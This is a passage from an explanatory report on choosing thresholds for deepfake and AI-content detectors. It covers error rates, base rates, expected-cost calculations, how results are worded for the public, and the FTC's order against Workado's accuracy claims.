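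That is a respectable figure. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) lists values from earlier research, including 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces and 2.0 for the blood test for prostate cancer. Values of 3 or more are rare. In one experiment in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, people asked to tell human voices from AI-generated ones averaged 1.30.

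### A better detector or a more cautious one

Psychologists call the position of the threshold the criterion. Moving it changes both error rates but does not change d'. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUC. Under the bell-curve assumption, the example detector's AUC is about 0.91. A better detector has a higher curve. Making a detector more cautious moves it down the same curve, which lowers both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

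Swets and colleagues give an example from breast screening. If radiologists act on a 5% chance of cancer, they might catch 80 of 100 cancers and alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. If they act on a 2% chance, they might catch 95 and alarm 50. d' is 1.68 in the first case and 1.64 in the second, so the radiologists are reading the images about equally well in both but are more willing to raise an alarm in the second.

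In tests by Lin and colleagues on political videos, the commercial tool Hive missed most fakes, while another, AI or Not, flagged most real videos. Most of this contrast comes from where the two companies put their thresholds. Neither tool separates real from fake videos well. Their values of d' are about 0.9 and 0.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 32 real videos.

People also have a threshold for calling something fake. *Is this real?* reports that human judges leaned towards calling images real, while an algorithm leaned towards calling videos fake.

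Correcting scores for the base rate keeps them in the same order, and Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that any adjustment that preserves order leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The correction can only move the threshold to a better or worse point on the curve.

At a threshold of 0.5, some detectors flag real images far more often than others. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing image detectors, compares detectors at that default. Three flagged fewer than 1% of real images, one flagged 41% to 43%, and another flagged 52% to 59%. If a developer keeps the default, how readily the tool flags images is an unintended result of its training.

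### Finding the cheapest threshold

Let p be the base rate, P_miss the share of fakes that the detector misses and P_false the share of real items that it flags. C_miss and C_false are the harms from one miss and one false alarm. The average harm per item is:

expected cost = p × C_miss × P_miss + (1 − p) × C_false × P_false

The best threshold makes this total as small as possible. To find it, consider a single item with a given score. If the detector flags the item, the expected harm is C_false times the chance that it is real. If the detector leaves it alone, the expected harm is C_miss times the chance that it is fake. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

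chance fake ÷ chance real > C_false ÷ C_miss

By Bayes' rule, the left side equals the odds of a fake before the check, p ÷ (1 − p), times the likelihood ratio of the score. For a single score, that ratio is the height of the fake hump divided by the height of the real hump at that point. Moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule:

flag when likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (C_false ÷ C_miss)

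At a base rate of 10%, the first factor is 9. If the two errors are equally harmful, the detector should flag only items whose scores are more than nine times as common among fakes as among real items. The table applies the rule to the example detector, whose scores are bell-shaped. The last row shows the detector as it stands.

| Assumed harms, 10% fakes | Likelihood ratio needed | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Flags that are right | Misses per 1,000 items | False alarms per 1,000 items |
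|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 43% | 1.8% | 73% | 57 | 16 |
| False accusation five times worse | 45 | 16% | 0.2% | 91% | 84 | 1 or 2 |
| Miss five times worse | 1.8 | 75% | 10% | 45% | 25 | 92 |
| Current threshold | 2.3 | 70% | 8% | 49% | 30 | 72 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the best threshold produces 73 errors per 1,000 items, compared with 102 for the current one. The current threshold is a good choice only if a miss is nearly four times as harmful as a false alarm, or if about 30% of the items are fake.

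The threshold of 2.3 also differs from the likelihood ratio of 8.75 for a flag from this detector. The 8.75 is an average over all flagged items, many of which score far above the threshold. A score just above the threshold is much weaker evidence.

If a detector's scores are calibrated and corrected for the base rate among its users, it should flag an item when the probability that the item is fake exceeds C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss), where C_false is the harm of a false accusation and C_miss is the harm of a missed fake. This threshold is 50% when the harms are equal, 83% when a false accusation is five times worse, and 17% when a missed fake is five times worse.

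Developers often choose a threshold on test data without accounting for the base rate. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes trying 99 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 and keeping the one with the best balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of real items left unflagged. This amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally harmful and that half of all items are fake. With this method, the example detector would catch 83% of fakes and flag 17% of real items. At a base rate of 10%, it would make 167 errors per 1,000 items, more than twice as many as necessary.

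Real scores are never exactly bell-shaped. BitMind's published results allow a rough check of the theory. From the image detector's error rates at its default threshold, the theory predicts a detection rate of 50% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the measured rate was 58%. For video, the prediction is 15% and the measured rate was 24%. The theory gives the right general picture, but a developer should use measured scores to set the final threshold.

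### When the better detector changes

Singh and colleagues compared their system, which combines five scores from three detectors, with the best of its components on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake faces. Both were right 94.7% of the time. The combined system caught 96% of the fakes and flagged 6.6% of the real faces, while the single detector caught 90% and flagged 0.7%. When fakes are rarer than in this half-fake test, a flag from the single detector is much more likely to be correct.

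| Share of fakes | Single detector: flags that are right | Combined system: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 93% | 62% |
| 1% | 57% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 1.4% |

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 items include 100 fakes. The single detector would miss about 10 fakes and raise 69 false alarms, while the combined system would miss 4 and raise 653. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the single detector does less harm unless more than half the items are fake. If a miss is five times worse, the combined system does less harm once fakes exceed about 17% of items.

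Some of this reversal comes from the combined system's lenient threshold. When Singh and colleagues chose a threshold for each system on separate images, the single detector was more accurate even on the half-fake mix (96.4% against 95.1%). If both thresholds are well chosen, which detector is better can change with the share of fakes only if the two ROC curves cross. Buyers usually get the vendor's threshold, though, so the table is closer to what they would experience.

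The error rates make the detectors look better than they are. All the fakes came from one generator released in 2019, and in the images that Singh and colleagues checked, the real and fake faces had different JPEG compression settings. On a second set of 80 screenshots, Singh and colleagues could not distinguish any system's performance from guessing.

### The detection cost function

Speech researchers have ranked systems by expected cost for decades. NIST has used a detection cost function since 1996 in its tests of speaker recognition, where a system decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. In the plan for its latest round, NIST (2024) gives both kinds of error the same cost and calculates the expected cost twice, assuming that the person is present in 1% of trials and then in 0.5%. It divides each result by the expected cost of always saying yes or always saying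 no, whichever is lower, and averages the two. A system that scores above 1 does worse than one that ignores the recordings.

ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for detectors of synthetic speech, judged them mainly by their equal error rate until its fifth edition. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) replaced that measure with a detection cost function, which assumes that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real recording. (The paper calls a rejected real recording a "miss" and an accepted fake a "false alarm", the reverse of the usage here.) Under these assumptions, a detector should flag a recording when its likelihood ratio exceeds 19 ÷ 10, or 1.9.

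Under the ASVspoof assumptions, the best threshold for the example detector is close to its current one. At the best threshold, the detector would catch 74% of fakes and flag 10% of real recordings. Its normalised cost would be about 0.45, less than half the cost of having no detector. Only about 28% of the recordings it flagged would be fake. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a second check, but a flag would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

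The stated base rate is separate from the share of fakes in the test data. About 80% of the recordings in the main ASVspoof 5 test were fake, but the formula weights the error rates as if 5% were, so researchers can collect plenty of fakes without assuming that fakes are common. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the plan for the previous edition, notes that anyone with a particular product in mind has to supply their own beliefs about base rates and costs. *t-DCF* (2018) points out that the costs can differ greatly between forensic work and online banking.

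The function has two versions. The minimum cost uses the best possible threshold, which researchers can find only because they know which recordings are fake. The actual cost uses the threshold that the formula prescribes, and it is low only if the detector's scores behave as likelihood ratios. ASVspoof 5 ranked entrants by the minimum cost, but the public would experience the actual cost. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building detectors of fake audio, shows how far apart the two can be. Calibrating one model's scores on separate data cut its actual cost on the ASVspoof 5 test from 0.417 to 0.224, while another model's fell only from 0.887 to 0.723.

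A threshold that suits one collection can also fail badly on another. Zhou and Wang took a speech detector with an equal error rate of 0.21% on its original test, kept the threshold from that test and ran the detector on recordings of public figures collected from the internet. It rejected 78.7% of the real speech as fake. Its equal error rate on the new recordings was 11.2%, but that figure assumes a new threshold, which can't be set without knowing which recordings are real.

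### The inconclusive band

A detector can have two thresholds. It flags items above the upper one, clears items below the lower one and calls the rest inconclusive. American law schools handle applications this way, according to Swets and colleagues. Applicants with a high index of grades and test scores are presumed admitted, those with a low index are presumed rejected, and a committee reads the files in the middle more closely.

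*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts how the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for declining to answer in 1970. Under this rule, a detector should decline when giving no answer would do less expected harm than either flagging or clearing. Suppose a miss and a false alarm each do 1 unit of harm and an inconclusive result does 0.2, perhaps because someone has to spend time on it. The detector should then decline whenever the chance of a fake is between 20% and 80%. If an inconclusive result does at least half as much harm as an error, the detector should never decline.

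For the example detector at a base rate of 10%, the results for 1,000 items are:

| | Fake | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 2 |
| Inconclusive | 52 | 73 |
| Not flagged | 29 | 825 |

The total cost is 29 + 2 + (0.2 × 125), or 56, compared with 73 for the best single threshold. The gain depends on what happens to the 125 inconclusive items. If nobody reviews them, more than half the fakes get no answer. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) evaluates such schemes by the share of a system's errors that enter the review queue, for a fixed review budget. The band does well by that measure, because the inconclusive eighth of the items contains 57% of the errors that the single threshold would make.

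An inconclusive result can also be evidence that an item is fake. In this example, 52 of the 125 inconclusive items (42%) are fake, compared with 10% of all items. When fakes are rare, most scores in the uncertain range are more common among fakes than among real items.

The band also makes it easy for a vendor to hide errors. The detector above is wrong in fewer than 4% of its definite answers, compared with 7% of all answers under a single threshold. A wider band would lower the figure further, until the tool answered only the easiest cases. The miss rate depends on how the vendor counts inconclusive results on fakes, a choice that firearms examiners also dispute. It is 29% if those results count as correct, about 60% if the vendor leaves them out and 81% if they count as errors. As in the firearms studies, the remedy is to publish separate counts.

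Declining to answer helps only if the detector's uncertain items are the ones it tends to get wrong. Few deepfake studies have checked this, according to *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026). Singh and colleagues provide some evidence that it holds for their set of faces. Of the combined system's 106 errors, 32 had scores within 0.1 of the threshold and only 7 scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. They did not show that the same holds for other kinds of image.

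A detector may also fail to answer because of a software fault in handling a damaged or oddly shaped file, which gives the user no information about whether the item is fake. Singh and colleagues fed their system an image one pixel wide and one pixel high. Four of the five scores came back empty, and the fifth put the chance of a fake at about 2%. The combined system reported a 99.85% chance that the image was fake, because nobody had trained it on missing scores. Requiring responses from at least two different kinds of detector would have prevented a verdict on that image. Developers should count these failures separately from inconclusive results.

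### Putting a price on the harms

The formula needs only the ratio between the two harms, so nobody has to put a separate number on a stolen vote or a ruined reputation. Every threshold implies such a ratio. At a base rate of 10%, the example detector's current setting implies that a miss is nearly four times as bad as a false alarm. Its developer may never have thought about this ratio, but users bear the consequences. Scurich and colleagues call the choice of an acceptable trade-off an inherently subjective value judgement, and the calculation makes that judgement explicit so that others can dispute it.

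A developer can set the threshold by fixing one error rate and accepting whatever the other turns out to be. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) uses this approach to compare how well chatbots detect AI-made images. When the chatbots could flag no more than 5% of real images, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, caught about 69.5% of the fakes, and most caught fewer than 30%. A cap on false positives is easy to explain and check, and it suits a developer who mainly wants to protect people from false accusations.

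A cap on the false alarm rate still implies a judgment about how bad false alarms are compared with misses. If the example detector may flag only 1% of real items, it catches 35% of fakes. At a base rate of 10%, that setting is best if a false alarm is about 1.5 times as bad as a miss. At a base rate of 1%, it is best only if a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who chooses a cap should therefore calculate the ratio it implies and consider whether that ratio is defensible.

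A rough ratio of the two harms is usually enough, as long as it correctly identifies which error is worse. If a developer assumed that a miss is five times worse than a false accusation when the reverse is true, the example detector would do about five times as much harm as it would at the correct threshold.

Both kinds of error become more harmful in the last days before a vote. If the two harms grow by the same factor, the best single threshold does not move, because their ratio is unchanged. It moves if one harm grows faster or if the base rate changes. With equal harms, a rise in the share of fakes from 10% to 20% lowers the required likelihood ratio from 9 to 4. The inconclusive band, by contrast, should widen as errors become more harmful, provided that someone can still review the items in time. On the last evening there may be nobody to do so, which makes an inconclusive result more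 harmful too.

### An unknown base rate

The base rate is uncertain, but small errors in estimating it add little harm. Suppose a developer sets the example detector's threshold for 10% fakes, with false alarms and missed fakes equally harmful. If the true share is 5% or 20%, the total harm is only about 9% higher than with the correct threshold. If the true share is 1%, the harm is 2.4 times as high as with the correct threshold, and users would be better off without the detector. The developer therefore mainly needs the right order of magnitude, which a random sample of uploads can usually provide.

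Setting the threshold automatically from unlabelled uploads is risky. Zhou and Wang tried a method that treats the highest-scoring quarter of recordings as real and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, then fits a new threshold between them (their scores run from fake to real). On the internet recordings, where 37% were fake, the method cut the share of real speech that the detector rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. On another collection, where 96% were fake, the detector accepted every fake because the method assumes a balanced mix of real and fake recordings.

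### A voter and an election officer

One threshold cannot serve every user well. Makers of early HIV blood tests chose thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began to diagnose patients, though discarding a good pint of blood is very different from alarming a healthy person. Swets and colleagues note that the thresholds also stayed the same for low-risk blood donors, with about 30 infections per 100,000 people, and visitors to methadone clinics, with about 45,000. If the harms of errors were the same in both groups, the best likelihood-ratio threshold would have been about 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors.

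A detector's maker can avoid this by keeping one model and offering different thresholds for different uses. An election officer whose staff check every flag before acting can tolerate many false alarms, since each one takes only some staff time. With the threshold set for misses that are five times worse than false alarms, the staff would check 167 flags in 1,000 items containing 100 fakes, and 75 of those flags would be correct. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* suggests a lenient threshold for news verification and a strict one for deciding whether a human made an artwork. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about phone fraud, where more false alarms can be justified when a flag leads to a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

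A voter who checks a clip at home has no staff and may post the verdict within minutes, so the strict setting suits that use better. It would flag about 17 of the same 1,000 items, of which one or two would be real. But it would miss 84 of the 100 fakes, and an unflagged item would still have an 8.6% chance of being fake, barely below the 10% chance before the check.

Each setting should be fixed in advance, with both of its error rates published. If users could move the threshold themselves, a politician could lower it until the detector flagged a genuine recording. The officer's lenient setting also carries a risk if its results leave the office, because other people could take a flag that means "check this" to mean "this is fake".

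## How to tell a non-expert what a result means

The words on a result page can mislead people even when the developer has chosen the threshold well. DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* describes what three voice detectors showed their users in August 2025. Hiya showed a graph of the recording, with stretches coloured green for authentic or red for synthetic, beside a gauge whose overall percentage could contradict the graph. Deepfake Total, from Germany's Fraunhofer institute, showed a gauge first and required an extra click to see the graph. DeepFake-O-Meter, from the University at Buffalo, let users run six audio models and gave a separate percentage for each. Those percentages could range from 0.1% to 99% for a single clip, and the site gave journalists no guidance on which model to believe. On all three sites, the accompanying text only repeated the score.

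### The percentage, the badge and the blank result

Most people will take "97% AI" to mean a 97% chance that the item is fake. This is correct only if the score is calibrated and corrected for the base rate. If a detector was calibrated on data that was half fake, but only 1% of uploads are fake, an uncorrected score of 97% means about a 25% chance that the item is fake. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) points out that moderation systems and newsrooms treat a detector's probability as a degree of trust, while researchers mostly report accuracy and seldom check the probabilities.

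Some users will read the percentage as a share of the picture. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) gives the example of a photograph that a tool rates "70 percent human" and "30 percent artificial". A reporter learns almost nothing from that rating about which parts AI changed, or whether the change affects what the picture shows.

People may also mistake a red badge for an accusation. Earlier research found that people correctly took "AI Generated" to describe how an item was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. A classifier has no evidence about intent, and can give the same badge to a forgery and to a holiday photograph brightened with an AI filter. Meta changed its own label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly marked their pictures.

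"No manipulation detected" sounds like confirmation that the file is real, although the example detector misses 30% of fakes. Psychologists have found an "implied truth effect" in which people trust news stories without a warning more when other stories carry one, because they assume the unmarked stories have passed a check.

### What people do with a detector's verdict

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on this question. It involved 304 people, nearly all of whom judged 20 short videos each. Participants used a slider to rate each video from certainly real to certainly fake. They then saw the probability given by the winning model from a large detection contest and could change their answer. They were right 66% of the time before they saw the score and 73% afterwards. The model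 alone was right about 80% of the sampled videos, so the average person did worse than the model even with its advice. Averaging many people's advised answers worked better than either the model or the unadvised crowd.

The gain depended on the model being right. Participants became 10.4% more accurate on average on the 40 videos the model classified correctly, and 2.7% less accurate on the 10 where it was wrong or undecided. Accuracy fell most when the model was confidently wrong. The model gave a fake video of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake, and the share of people who identified it correctly fell from 56% to 34%. For a fake of Vladimir Putin, which the model rated at 8%, the share fell from 70% to 55%. The median participant spent three seconds reconsidering.

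The fakes and the model are long out of date, but a confident wrong score would probably mislead people in the same way today. The website also told participants that half the videos were fakes. Users of a public detector aren't told how common fakes are, so the experiment cannot show how people handle a score when fakes are rare. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the data to argue for collecting human and machine judgements separately and combining them, instead of showing people the machine's answer.

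People are also poor at knowing when they need help. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 two real and two fake videos of public figures, without a detector. Participants were right about 79% of the real videos and 72% of the fakes, but their average confidence was nearly identical (3.57 and 3.56 out of 5). The sample was young and self-selected, and the gap in accuracy was barely statistically significant. Still, a page that advises people to run a detector "if you are unsure" will not help someone who is confident that a fake is real. Pictures may differ from video. In *Is this real?*, people did no better than chance on face images and reported low confidence when they judged the fakes.

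Professionals also rely too much on detectors. CJR describes a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists who had detection tools sometimes trusted them too much, especially when the result matched their first instinct or their other checks were inconclusive. Results that contradicted their other checks added to their confusion, and some journalists became suspicious of other people in the scenario.

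The largest recent experiment tested labels on social media posts instead of results that users had asked for. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether they believed the claims in 24 posts. The posts were split evenly among the four combinations of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-made picture. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-made picture. For a third group, one in three posts had a wrong label or lacked one it should have had.

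Participants treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. They rejected false claims with AI pictures slightly more often when the picture was labelled (84.9% against 82.1%). But they also believed fewer true claims that came with labelled pictures, and more false claims that came with ordinary, unlabelled photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without (a d' of 0.41 against 0.47). They were also more likely to believe a false claim if its AI picture lacked the label it should have had. Labels did not change how confident participants felt.

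These effects are small, and people who choose to upload a picture may read the result more carefully than people scrolling past a label. Their direction is still worrying, because the "AI-Generated" label was neutral and the instructions explained what it meant. About three-quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

Explanations might help people judge a result, but the evidence is thin. *LayLens* (2025) tested a tool that rewrites technical explanations in plain language and shows a plausible original beside the suspect image. Its 15 participants found the simple versions clearer and easier to understand, but not significantly more accurate, and 80% said the experience had made them more confident about spotting deepfakes. All ten images were fakes, so the study could not test the main danger of adding explanations, which is that a fluent explanation of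 a false alarm might persuade people that a real picture is fake.

### Five ways to word one flag

A flag from the example detector can be put in at least five ways.

| Wording | Example | What it gets across | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare percentage | "97% AI" | How high the item scored | Both error rates and the base rate |
| Counts | "Of 100 such flags, about 49 are right" | How often a flag is wrong | Holds for one base rate only, here 10% |
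| Likelihood ratio | "Fakes get this flag about 9 times as often as real items do" | The strength of the evidence, whatever the base rate | The chance that this item is fake |
| Verbal scale | "Limited support for the item being fake" | Rough strength, without numbers | The size of the effect, and a shared meaning |
| Inconclusive | "The detector could not decide" | That the tool has limits | Whatever evidence the score did contain |

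The natural-frequency experiments found that counts are the easiest to understand. Counts also show plainly that the detector can be wrong, but each count is correct for only one base rate.

A likelihood ratio avoids that problem, which is why forensic scientists often favour it, but people easily misread it. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) gives the example of a ratio of 100, which a layperson may take to mean that the suspect is 100 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. A reader who made it with the example detector would think a flagged item was 9 times as likely to be fake as real, but at a base rate of 10% the odds are about even.

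Jurors may also pay little attention to how large the ratio is. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes a 2018 study by Brandon Garrett and others, who gave people fingerprint evidence with ratios from 10 to 100,000. Their estimates of the chance that the prints came from the suspect did not differ significantly. If detector users respond the same way, a developer who cut false alarms tenfold and reported only the better ratio would see little change in how people treated a flag.

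Statisticians also disagree about the method. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer argued that the theory behind likelihood ratios covers a person's own decisions and does not justify an expert passing a ratio to somebody else. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. Lund and Iyer's objection is weaker for a detector than for a human examiner, because a developer can count how often fakes and real items are flagged and need not ask users to adopt anyone's personal judgement.

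Forensic scientists devised verbal scales to spare juries the numbers. One from 2000, which *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (2020) reproduces, works as follows:

| Likelihood ratio | Support |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Limited |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| Over 10,000 | Very strong |

The example detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 8.75, which gives "limited" support that an item is fake. Its "nothing found" result is about three times as common for real items as for fakes, which gives "limited" support that an item is real. Both are far below "strong" support. For its flag to reach that level, a detector that catches 70% of fakes would have to flag fewer than 0.07% of real items. To show that it does, its maker would have to test it on more than 4,000 real items without a false alarm.

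The boundaries between labels also cause trouble. If the 8% false-alarm rate came from a test on 1,000 real items, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 11, so the same test could justify either "limited" or "moderate".

Verbal labels can also overstate the evidence. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed tests of specialists who compare faces in photographs. In one test, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs. For the pair with the strongest evidence of a match, 30 examiners chose "strong support", but the likelihood ratio calculated from all the answers was only about 27. Some forensic scales reserve "strong support" for ratios of 1,000 or more. The organisers chose the pairs partly for difficulty, so clearer photographs might produce higher ratios, but Aggadi and colleagues concluded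 that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* raises the same concern about firearms examiners. A detector's "very likely fake" deserves the same suspicion until its maker has tied the phrase to measured error rates.

The wording of a result may matter less when people read a whole report. The review *Current state* describes a study by Bali and Martire in which lay readers of a complete expert report reached similar assessments whether it used a likelihood ratio, another statistic, a verbal term or a plain category. Earlier studies that found differences had given people only snippets. A detector's result page is closer to a snippet, so its wording probably matters.

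*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends putting the number before any verbal equivalent. It suggests that a small table of example starting odds, with the odds after the evidence beside them, might work better than a verbal scale. For a public detector, this means giving counts under two base rates. Counts are clear, and showing them for two base rates lets readers see that the answer depends on where the item came from.

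It is harder to decide whether to show the confidence score as well. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) advises against disclosing scores even to trusted partners who query a detector automatically, because a forger who obtains them can adjust a fake until its score falls. A plain label tells forgers much less, but it also tells honest users much less. A developer could compromise by using two grades of flag, if each has its own tested error counts.

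### A flag, written out

The following text is for the example detector. The version, date and blind spots are invented, and a real developer would substitute its own.

> **This picture may be AI-made or altered.** Our tool's flag is a reason to check further, but it does not prove that the picture is fake, and it cannot show who made it or why. When we tested the tool (version 3.2) on 4 November 2026, it flagged 70 of every 100 fakes and wrongly flagged 8 of every 100 real pictures. How far to trust a flag depends on how common fakes are among pictures like yours. If 1 in 10 is fake, about 49 of every 100 flags are right and 51 are wrong. If 5 in 10 are fake, about 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The second case applies only if you have other reasons for doubt, such as an anonymous source and no other pictures of the event. Wrong flags are more common on screenshots, forwarded copies, filtered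 photographs and pictures with text over them. Before you share this picture or accuse anyone, it helps to look for its earliest copy, other photographs of the same event and a fact-check, and to ask whoever took it for the original file if you can. If you took it yourself, you can report a wrong flag here.

The headline uses "flagged" and "may be" because many people will read only the headline or share a screenshot of it alone. It avoids "deepfake" and "manipulated", which people hear as accusations. The two base rates are the ends of the range assumed earlier for items that users find suspicious. A tool whose users check everything they see would need a line for a base rate of 1 in 100.

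The last sentence is for people the tool has wrongly accused. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which tested a labelling system with 15 creators and 15 viewers, argues that a flag should include its basis, the conditions under which it was tested and the ways it fails, and that people should be able to contest it. Otherwise, a photographer may have to hand over private production records to rebut a false flag.

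### "Nothing found", written out

> **This tool found no sign of AI, but that does not show that the picture is real.** When we tested version 3.2 on 4 November 2026, it missed 30 of every 100 fakes. If 1 in 10 pictures like yours is fake, 3 or 4 of every 100 with this result are still fakes. If 5 in 10 are fake, that rises to about 25. The tool is most likely to miss small AI edits to real photographs and pictures from generators released since the test. It does not check captions, dates or places, so a real picture may still come with a false story. Before you rely on this picture, it would help to find out who first published it and when, and to compare it with other pictures of the same event. If it tells you when, where or whether to vote, your election office can confirm whether that is correct.

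An inconclusive result needs its own explanation. "No evidence either way" would often be false, because items with this result can be fake more often than average. The page could read, "The tool could not classify this picture as real or fake. In our tests, pictures with this result were fake more often than average." If the software failed to read the file, the page should state that instead.

No experiment has tested these texts on users. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study in which people judged deepfakes again after learning the right answers, found that many errors persisted. It concludes that only controlled experiments can show whether detector results, displays of uncertainty or explanations improve people's judgement. A developer could run one cheaply by showing two groups the same items, one with a bare percentage and the other with the full text. Most of the items should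 be real, and the set should include false alarms and misses. The most informative measure would be how often people abandon a correct answer because the detector was wrong, since average accuracy across all items can rise even when this happens more often.

### What "98% accurate" leaves out

Many users see an accuracy claim on a product page before they see any result. Suppose three detectors are each tested on 500 fakes and 500 real items, and each classifies 980 of the 1,000 correctly. All three can advertise 98% accuracy.

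| Fakes missed | Real items flagged | Flags that are right if 1% of uploads are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 20% |
| 10 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 33% |
| 20 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 62% or more |

The last figure is a lower limit because a detector that raises no false alarms on 500 real items could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

To make the claim meaningful, the page must give both error rates, the counts behind them and the basic details of the test. One sentence can give most of this: "In November 2026, version 3.2 caught 490 of 500 fakes from 40 generators and wrongly flagged 10 of 500 real phone photographs; it gave an answer on every item." A buyer can then use their own base rate to work out how likely a flagged item is to be fake.

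### The Workado order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, has acted against one such claim. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from the students' results on academic text and did not test the tool on marketing copy, which was most of what its customers submitted. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written material.

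The FTC's news release of April 2025 blurred the difference between those two numbers. It gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text as 53%, which is actually its detection rate, and quoted an official who said that it "did no better than a coin toss". If the 74.5% came from the same test and half the texts were AI-written, which the complaint does not state, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of human writing, while a coin toss would flag half. The comparison is more careful in the complaint, which applies it only to customers who want to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy.

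The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. The order covers images as well as text and lasts at least 20 years. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the commission approved the final order 3–0, according to a later FTC release.

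The order also lists the records that Workado must keep for any such claim. They would serve any detector's maker as a checklist:

- the test protocol, and the reasons for choosing its measures
- the test data, their sources and the share of each class
- how the processing of the test data differed from that of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training items out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected uses
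- the statistical analysis, including tables of correct and wrong verdicts

Workado must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including customers' complaints, but it does not have to show any of these records to the public. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the second also wanted the company to publish the tool's effectiveness on its website. The commission declined because it considered the duty to have evidence sufficient protection. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a summary of the evidence within a day of making a claim, but the final order does not include it.

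The order sets no minimum accuracy, does not require separate figures for misses and false alarms, and applies only to Workado. A newsroom or election office considering another company's detector can ask for the same records before signing a contract.

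## Who should get the detector, and how its errors are caught afterwards

After testing a detector, setting its threshold and writing its result page, a developer has to decide who may use it. A false alarm does little harm if the person who sees it traces the item before telling anyone, but a great deal if that person posts it to thousands of followers. Some developers have opened their detectors to everyone, and others have admitted only journalists and researchers. The UK's election regulator plans to run a tool itself and pass on what its staff confirm. Whoever uses the detector, testing before release won't find every error, so the developer also needs a way to find the rest.

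### Open to everyone

TrueMedia.org, an American non-profit that worked against political disinformation, at first gave its detector only to media organisations. On 18 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election, it opened the tool to everyone for free. Its founder, Oren Etzioni, argued in *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024) that "it is critical that everyone has the tools they need" to check what they see and hear.

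The argument is strongest for people who have no fact-checker to turn to. Fakes spread in family and neighbourhood chat groups that outsiders cannot see. A small local newsroom rarely knows a forensic specialist, and a voter who receives a clip the day before an election may have nobody to ask. Withholding a well-tested detector would not stop people from checking clips. They would use free classifiers and chatbots, which are easy to find and in many cases worse.

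TrueMedia analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips in less than a year, according to *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). The launch announcement called the technology "best-in-class" but gave no error rates. If a tenth of the items were fake and the tool had the same error rates as the example detector, it would have raised about 4,300 false alarms and missed 1,800 fakes.

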